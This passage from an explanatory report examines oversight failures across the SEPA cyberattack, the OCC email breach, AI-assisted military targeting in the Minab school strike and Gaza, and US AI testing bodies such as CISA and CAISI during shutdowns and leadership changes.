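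The rest of the recovery was slow. SEPA planned 103 recovery projects for March to June 2021, but Azets found that SEPA needed to clarify which came first and had no high-level plan for the period after June. SEPA also decided to build new systems instead of restoring its old ones, so some of the recovery time went into reforms it had already wanted. The Scottish Parliament's *The 2020/21 audit of the Scottish Environment Protection Agency* quotes the Auditor General's report as saying that SEPA was still reinstating some systems more than twelve months after the attack.

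### Records that SEPA could not recover

SEPA permanently lost some pollution data in a cyberattack. A former SEPA boss called the loss a "disaster" and suggested that "chancers and criminals" could have been given "a free pass", according to Democrat Online's *Pollution data permanently lost because of cyber attack* (2022). SEPA replied that it was confident of recovering the most important environmental data.

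The former boss's suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out because the records were lost. A regulator needs earlier readings to show that a factory's pollution has risen, and in 2021 SEPA could not go back and measure a river as it had been in 2019. The IAEA has a similar problem with Iran's uranium. SEPA could ask companies for copies of their earlier submissions, but a company that had broken its permit would have little reason to look hard for them.

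The attack also prevented auditors from overseeing SEPA properly. Staff had to recreate accounting records from bank statements, and auditors could not fully examine the finances, including £42 million of contract income, according to STV News' *Sepa continues to count cost of 2020 cyberattack, report says*. The auditor issued a disclaimer of opinion on the 2020/21 accounts, according to a Scottish Parliament briefing (2022). A disclaimer means the auditor had too little evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. The following year's accounts still received only a qualified opinion, according to Audit Scotland's *2021/22 audit of Scottish Environment Protection Agency* (2022), a letter written almost two years after the attack.

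Auditors could not verify £42 million of SEPA's income, so that sum should not count as a loss. SEPA did write off £2 million in fees because the records were lost. In February 2022 the Auditor General said the full cost of the attack was still unknown.

### Hackers in the OCC's email for 21 months

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 banks, which hold roughly two thirds of the assets in the US banking system. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity in its email system, and the next day the OCC shut out intruders who had been reading its email since May 2023. They had access to more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, and roughly 150,000 messages, according to Banking Dive.

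Outside checks during those 21 months had been reassuring. For fiscal 2024, an official audit gave the OCC's security programme a Level 4 maturity rating on a five-level scale. In March 2024 a security company found no sign of advanced intruders in the OCC's on-premises network, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). That finding may well have been correct, because the hackers were in the OCC's cloud email, which the check did not cover, and a later investigation found that they had not moved into the on-premises network.

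The hackers saw highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which the OCC used in its examinations. When the OCC (2025) notified Congress of the breach on 8 April, its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to remedy the "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" that had contributed to it.

Banks feared that the hackers had also seen the reports on cyber defences and the vulnerability assessments that banks regularly give the OCC. These could show an attacker where to attack next. By mid-April the OCC had not told the banks whether the stolen emails contained any of this material, according to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*.

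### Why large banks stopped sending information

The OCC's first public notice, on 26 February, made the breach sound minor. The OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Many banks learned of the breach only from news reports in April, according to Sagalow (2025). The OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, almost nine weeks after it confirmed the intrusion.

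By then JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had paused electronic sharing with the OCC, according to unnamed sources cited by Robertson and colleagues. Bank of America reportedly did the same, but Citigroup did not. Robertson and colleagues mention that Citigroup was under a consent order, which put it under tighter OCC supervision than its peers. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had not usually emailed such material anyway.

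The OCC's legal powers had not changed, but it depended on banks to send much of the information it needed, and they now had reason to think anything they sent might reach an attacker. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled a "fundamental breakdown" of the OCC's authority to examine banks. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the banks' position was reasonable because they also have confidentiality obligations to others.

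Weber's description seems too strong, because examiners stationed at the banks still had access to the information. The OCC lost a convenient channel and had to rely on those examiners. Paper and flash drives were other possible substitutes. The description would have been closer to accurate if the pause had been longer or had affected banks without examiners on site.

In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), four trade groups explained that banks had followed their usual procedures for a hacked supplier, which are to disconnect, stop sending sensitive data and reconnect once the supplier meets the bank's own security standards. US regulators themselves expect banks to control such risks. Some OCC examiners, apparently at odds with headquarters, still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the existing channels. SEPA's partners had also cut their network connections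 to it early on, which Police Scotland recognised as a way to protect the partners' own systems.

The trade groups also complained that the OCC had far exceeded the 36 hours it gives banks to report a serious incident. Whether it did depends on when the 36 hours start. For banks, they start when the bank determines that an incident is serious enough to report. The OCC classified its breach as a major incident on 7 April and announced this the next day, but it had known since 12 February that someone had broken in. In the same letter, the trade groups also asked for fewer overlapping examinations and fewer requests for data.

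### The agreement of July 2026

In June 2025 banks were still reconnecting to the OCC's systems. The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC did not issue a common policy until 16 July 2026, 15 months after reports of the pause, when they released a joint statement on highly sensitive information. This category includes network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a bank's systems) and plans for replacing senior managers, according to WBK's *Federal Banking Regulators Institute New Protocols for Protecting Highly Sensitive Supervisory Information*.

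The agencies will rely on each bank to identify such material, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. Examiners can read it on site or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version, instead of storing a copy. If they still need a copy, they can obtain one with their superiors' approval, according to the OCC (2026). The federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) also insisted they would have access to the information "at all times during an examination".

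In return, the agencies committed to notifying banks of breaches, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026). The OCC has also begun aligning its own security controls with the standards it uses to examine banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from the industry group SIFMA, recommends that penetration test results and detailed network diagrams never leave the bank. It encourages samples, summaries and screenshots instead of full files, and favors spoken briefings on security matters wherever possible. Some banks already decline to hand over certain files.

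These methods would reduce the harm from another breach, but they give the bank more control over its own examination. An examiner who receives a summary relies on the bank to decide what matters, much as the FDA's investigators relied on factory staff to point the camera. A summary could easily leave out a changed model assumption like the one at SVB. Software that records every document an examiner opens could also show the bank what the examiner suspects.

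The OCC is safer with fewer copies of banks' files, because every extra copy gives hackers another chance to steal them. SEPA, by contrast, lost records because it had no copy that the attackers could not reach. If a regulator leaves the only copy with the company it oversees, the evidence can be destroyed by an attack on that company or by the company itself, if deleting it is to its benefit. A regulator could limit the risks of both theft and loss by keeping a small set of essential records offline and reading the rest on the company's systems.

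### Why AI regulators and testers face the same risk

According to SIFMA, financial regulators often ask banks for AI models, data sources, governance documents and validation records. The OCC's public accounts of the breach describe the stolen material too broadly to tell whether it included any of these.

A specialist AI regulator or testing body may hold equally sensitive material, including unpublished test results and reports of unfixed vulnerabilities, and may have access to unreleased models. A vulnerability report, like a bank's penetration test, shows an attacker where a system is weak. If many organisations use the same model, one stolen report could endanger all of them. An overseer that tests several developers' models also collects their secrets in one place. The trade groups argued that bank regulators' systems attract attackers because they hold sensitive information on many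 banks.

After a breach at its overseer, an AI developer would have the same reasons as JPMorgan to stop sharing information. The consequences would depend on the overseer's other means of access. The OCC had a legal right to examine banks, and it had staff inside the largest ones. A testing body that works remotely under a voluntary agreement has neither, so a developer that suspended the body's access could halt all testing until it was satisfied with the body's security. The testing body could reduce this risk by running its tests on the developer's systems, much as bank examiners may now review sensitive files on banks' systems, but it would then need its own protected record of the results.

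## AI-assisted targeting in the Gaza and Iran wars

In a war, armed forces mostly check their own AI systems, and the officers who check them work for the commanders who want to strike. The United States relied heavily on AI when it attacked Iran in 2026. On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary military investigation found that the missile was American and that the target data were out of date. People disagree about how much AI, and the speed it made possible, are to blame.

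### What a targeting support system does

A targeting support system gathers intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan attacks. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven brings satellite images, radar and reports from human sources into one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, taking into account the fuel and munitions each would need, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

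Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, summarizes documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer adds it to the target list.

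Under US doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Several groups can stop a mistake before and after that decision, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps records on foreign military sites; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images; and Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East.

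| When | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Long before a war | DIA analysts | Whether the record of a site is right |
| While preparing a target | Central Command officers, with newer satellite images | Whether older data still hold |
| While the target is on the list | Military lawyers | Whether an attack would be lawful |
| Before approval, if someone asks for it | Intelligence staff ("target vetting") | Whether the underlying intelligence is accurate |
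| 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Human reviewers | Whether anything looks odd, with software to compare images if needed |
| After the strike | Damage assessors | What the strike hit and what it achieved |

How much protection multiple checks give depends on whether the checkers use different evidence. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of errors. Fewer than 1% of errors get past all three if each uses its own evidence, but 20% get through if all three rely on the same record, because they miss the same errors.

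### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. The speed also protected American aircrews. The general in charge of Air Force special operations said threat warnings now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

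The 86 seconds are the gap between strikes and do not show how long anyone spent checking a target. The base at Minab was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti's sources, so analysts could have checked it long before the war. If a proper check takes two hours, including a look at recent images, fifty analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The two hours are a guess, but The New York Times reported that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military's regional commands. A thorough check of the first day's targets therefore seems to have been possible.

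Operators have much less time to review targets that turn up during the fighting. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this window "exceedingly small". He also thought leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

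### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times established from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the rest of the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data* reports that the school also had a website, and Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

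The DIA's target data still labelled the building as military. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. The Los Angeles Times reported these details, which The Decoder summarises.

According to the same reporting, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the analyst had detected the error but nobody remedied it. Senator Tim Kaine asked the defence secretary in a letter why the school had stayed on the list for years and "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate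 military target" (Kaine, 2026).

The age of the satellite images does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. A fence alone does not show that a building is a school, but it was a reason to look again at one that the record still listed as part of the base.

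Central Command's officers used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with newer images. The software for preparing targets contained alerts that old intelligence needed re-verifying, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, according to a later article by CNN's reporter, Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

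Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting of the intelligence, which might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is also unclear whether the reviewers in the last two days asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

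Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession that morning, and that between 170 and 264 students were present.

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182 and differ most on the number of children. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Just Security counts at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. Figures from Iranian officials also vary. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva cited 150 students, The New York Times quotes a figure of at least 175 people, and state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

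### What the Pentagon has not published

There is strong public evidence that the United States fired the missile, but only weak evidence about why. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and the United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The accounts of the database, the 2019 note and the bypassed alerts come from anonymous sources or reporters' reconstructions, and the Pentagon, the US defence department, has not confirmed them.

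The US military normally investigates its own strikes in stages. Assessors first establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target, and they did this within a week of the attack on Minab. In a third stage, analysts, usually at the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They thought senior leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job.

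A US official gave Cohen a more ordinary explanation, which was that the strike clearly needed an independent investigation by someone outside Central Command, and that this was meant to replace the third stage. Another source thought the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead together. Either way, only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, while other commanders who might have learned from them were still attacking Iran.

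The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings in July, and Kaine asked for answers by 14 August. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections to release them. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

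Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg in September that it had identified a series of failures, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). They listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Without the report itself, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigator gave each failure or what "heavy reliance" meant in practice.

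### Civilian-protection staff cut before the war

In the year before the war, the Pentagon cut most of the staff it had been building up to prevent and investigate harm to civilians. The effort began with a 2022 plan that set 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained military staff and developed tools for them, and a shared database of civilian harm.

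The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. According to the internal report, the department made the cuts across its organisation before the end of September 2025, five months before the first strikes on Iran.

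The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, assessed the plan in May 2026. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They stopped paying for the database, which was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, and the steering committee stopped meeting. One regional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The department had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline.

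Some of the problems began before the proposals. Fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The programme would probably have missed its deadline anyway, though by much less.

The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to comply with the law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was needed, and the recommendation remains unresolved. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on a House committee, told an Army leader that the department was already breaking the law.

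Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out in 2025, called the inspector general's findings a "whitewash" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*. He argued that officials had singled out the whole programme for closure. Just Security notes that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general, and that the successor's ties to the administration raised doubts about the office's independence. Such ties would be more likely to soften the findings than to exaggerate them.

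It is much less clear whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school. The database entry was already wrong when the centre opened in 2023 and stayed wrong while the centre was fully staffed. A larger team at Central Command might have pressed for another review of targets near towns, but a defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

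The cuts had a clearer effect on what the military knew afterwards. In May 2026, Cooper told senators that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 strikes. When a senator cited reports of attacks on 22 schools and several hospitals, Cooper replied that there was no way to corroborate them. The database that the Pentagon had abandoned could have helped to do so. Airwars, a British monitoring group, had recorded more than 300 incidents in Iran by then. Israel was also bombing Iran, so some of these incidents may not have involved American strikes, and some of the reports may be wrong. Even so, the command probably knew of only one incident because it was doing little to look for others.

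Outsiders also had trouble reporting harm. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the regional command responsible and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the centre, which by then had a staff of nine. Officials told The Intercept that these nine people could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

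Meanwhile, the centre was developing an AI assistant to help staff assess the civilian population around a possible target. In an Army exercise, it cut assessment time by 97%. A current defence official said that a related tool, which drew on the wider use of Maven, provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Faster assessments could help a small staff, but The Intercept gives no figure for their accuracy, and someone still has to read them before the strike.

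### Human error, speed and AI

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to a kind of human error common in war. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused it. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

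People who have worked on targeting also blame poor practice. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that outdated images were common and should only be the start of an assessment, and he called the strike a failure of fundamental targeting standards. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. This shortage, like the staff cuts, existed before the war.

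Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare many more images than people can and also search public websites. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. Such checks would be cheap and might well have flagged the school. But they would only have produced an alert, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the alerts they already had.

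Others were more concerned about speed. Feldstein warned that quick reviews make it harder for people to keep meaningful control over what they strike, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when a system does so much of the work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thought that having someone check the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

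The two sides disagree about whether the target came from an old list or an AI-generated one. Albergotti's sources believe that the base was on the old list of fixed targets, and Kaine also refers to preselected lists. Maven's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, so it may have had little to do with choosing this one. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, although it also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Maven's logs could settle the question, because they should record when the building entered the list, who or what put it there and how long anyone looked at it.

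On the evidence so far, an AI model probably did not mistake a school for a naval base. People had recorded the building as military, and the record was out of date. If CNN's sources are right, people also overrode a warning from the software at the last stage, which is the opposite of relying too much on automation. AI could still have contributed by enabling the military to prepare so many strikes for a single day. Commanders who wanted 1,000 targets at once had more reason to ignore a warning that would have removed some of them.

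Knowing the number of alerts would help in judging the commanders' decision. Re-checking the targets with alerts would have taken little time if there were only a few dozen. If most targets on the list had alerts, they would have been nearly useless for deciding which to check first, much like the sepsis alerts that overwhelmed nurses in Michigan. Even then, the commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed targets near civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

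### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Israel was using AI to recommend targets before the American campaign in Iran. The Washington Institute names two of the Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Lavender suggested men it rated as likely militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that officers in the war that began in October 2023 spent about 20 seconds checking a target Lavender had suggested. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

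One officer spending 20 seconds on each suggestion could review 1,000 in about five and a half hours. The military could then truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target, although the review would have caught few errors. The officers spoke anonymously, and their account does not establish how long other units took. The military's denial describes what its rules required, which may differ from what tired officers did during the war.

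A short check can be useful. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested rarely gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice, even with a countdown running, but they could examine the tissue themselves. An officer looking at a name and a score on a screen has little to judge in 20 seconds, and finding out whether a man is a fighter may take hours of work on other sources.

The reviewers of the Minab site had much more time, with nearly seven years between the analyst's note and the strike. They kept approving the building as a target because the note was in a different system. If the officers' account is right, a rule giving every reviewer ten minutes instead of 20 seconds might have prevented some wrongful strikes in Gaza. At Minab, it would have helped only if the reviewers had used the time to look at a new image or search for the school's website.

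## US government AI testing during shutdowns, a war and a security alarm

The Iran war exposed the United States to more cyberattacks. When the war began, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already sent home about two thirds of its staff because Congress had not renewed its funding. CISA helps American organisations defend their networks and warns of threats, which now include AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, tests face recognition software, and a small centre inside NIST tests the most capable AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, these bodies variously lost staff, money, leaders and permission to publish, but emergencies caused only some of those losses.

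### Face recognition tests in the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 (AERA, *Federal Government Shutdown Ends, Funding and Data Activities Resume*, 2025). The Commerce Department planned to keep only 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 employees at work (Friedman, *Shutdown plans*, 2025). NIST suspended its evaluations of face recognition, face analysis and iris recognition software. It processed no submissions and answered no enquiries during the shutdown (Biometric Update, *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*).

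The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation covers verification (whether a traveller is the person in the passport photo) and identification (whether a face matches anyone in a large collection), according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers software that examines an image without identifying anyone, such as programs that predict when a photo is too poor for a reliable match. NIST has also tested whether accuracy differs between demographic groups, and a December 2019 report covered nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

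Companies that sell this software cite NIST's results as evidence of accuracy, and some schedule product launches and sales around them. Government agencies also use such software, and biometric screening continued at airports and borders throughout the shutdown. The shutdown probably had little effect on systems already in use, because pausing the tests did not make their algorithms less accurate. But NIST could not test new versions, so a buyer choosing one in October had no NIST result for it.

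Before the shutdown, the same tests had already been closed for just over a month for an upgrade, and had reopened only on 8 September, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. They were open for just over three of the roughly 14 weeks from early August to 12 November.

A funding lapse stops most of an agency's work by law, but officials have some choice over what counts as essential. NIST, for example, kept updating its public database of software vulnerabilities but treated the face recognition tests as nonessential.

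The administration also laid people off during the shutdown, which the lapse in funding did not require. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the White House budget office, in a filing, put layoffs at the Commerce Department at about 600 by mid-October, while a department official said the total was closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. Fewer than 40 of the layoffs were at NIST, or about 1% of its staff. The lapse temporarily sent home about 66% of NIST's staff.

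### CISA during the Iran war

Congress let funding for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, lapse in mid-February 2026 in a dispute over immigration enforcement, though it funded the rest of the government. Days earlier, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had told a House committee that only a third of the agency's staff would work during a shutdown. They would handle immediate needs and imminent threats, and CISA would stop looking for vulnerabilities proactively, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026).

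In reports from these months, CISA's staff is down by either one third or two thirds, and both figures are right because they count different losses. CISA had permanently lost about a third of its workforce over the previous year through the administration's efforts to shrink government. The funding lapse then sent home two thirds of those who remained. For every nine people who worked at CISA in early 2025, about three had left permanently by February 2026, four were at home waiting for funding to resume, and two were at work.

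The war began about two weeks into the lapse. CISA told S&P Global (2026) in March that it could still respond to imminent threats and run its 24-hour operations centre, but had suspended security assessments, training and exercises for state and local governments and private organisations. It had also stopped issuing timely directives to federal agencies and working on a rule that will require companies to report serious cyber incidents. Congress had wanted that rule by October 2025.

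Like the review team in the worked example, CISA had fewer staff and more to do. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told S&P Global that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried out few cyberattacks, but that activity by pro-Iranian Russian hackers surged from 28 February to 2 March. Some of those hackers claimed to have broken into American industrial control systems, but CrowdStrike had not been able to verify this. In early April, CISA and other agencies reported that hackers aligned with Iran had disrupted control systems at several critical infrastructure sites, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026).

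Neither account connects an attack to an assessment that CISA cancelled. Nick Andersen, who had become CISA's acting director by April, said the attackers mostly targeted unsecured devices connected to the internet. Proactive scanning can find such devices, so it might have prevented some of the damage. But many owners ignore warnings, and CISA had fewer people to issue them even before the lapse.

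Some industries had prepared to manage without CISA. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association told S&P Global that, because of the staff cuts of 2025, the trade group had listed the government programmes it relied on and found replacements where it could. Public power companies were less worried, because many Homeland Security officials they knew were still at work.

In the week of 13 April, before its funding was restored, the department recalled employees after President Trump ordered it to pay them with money provided under another law. CISA could still spend money only on salaries unless it obtained a legal exception, and much of its preparatory work and outreach remained off limits. Most of its preventive work had yet to restart that week. The agency also cancelled plans to take on summer interns from a government scholarship programme for cyber talent.

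By then, CISA had gone without normal funding for roughly half of the previous six and a half months. The administration was proposing further cuts of up to $707 million for the next fiscal year.

### Late access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to the public. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. According to Axios' *Scoop*, CISA was not among them, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends government networks, was using the model and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly testing it.

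Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, but the agency could not see for itself what weaknesses the model would find. Many power companies and banks rely on CISA to tell them which weaknesses to fix first. CISA got full access only in about the second week of June, some seven weeks after Axios' report. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* adds that the White House had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

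It is unclear from Axios's sources why CISA had to wait. The funding lapse may have slowed negotiations, since the NSA and the Commerce Department had their normal funding and got access sooner. The earlier departures may also have left CISA with fewer people to pursue access, or Anthropic and the White House may have put other agencies first.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

The Biden administration created the Commerce Department's testing centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), under the same order on terminology that the OCC follows (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces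 ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

The centre's leaders changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then while also serving as director of NIST.

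The centre took on more work between these departures. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer gives the ratio as almost six to one because it also counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which brings the centre's money for 2026 to about $15 million. The British institute has between $80 million and $90 million and more than three times as many staff.

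Money seems to affect what the two bodies find. The safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISI. The comparison is rough, because developers choose what to list and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

### The order of 2 June and the halt to publication

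The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, set up a new testing process largely outside the centre. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it cannot be used to create compulsory licences. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of several bodies that the three agencies consult.

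The order therefore gave a central role to CISA, which could pay only salaries for much of the spring. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order does not say how the agencies will find the staff. It is also unclear what happens if they have not finished testing after 30 days, or if the developer disputes their findings. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

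About a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says CAISI was to continue testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

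On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence on the decision. The new classified process could not have informed the decision either, because the agencies still had seven weeks to develop it.

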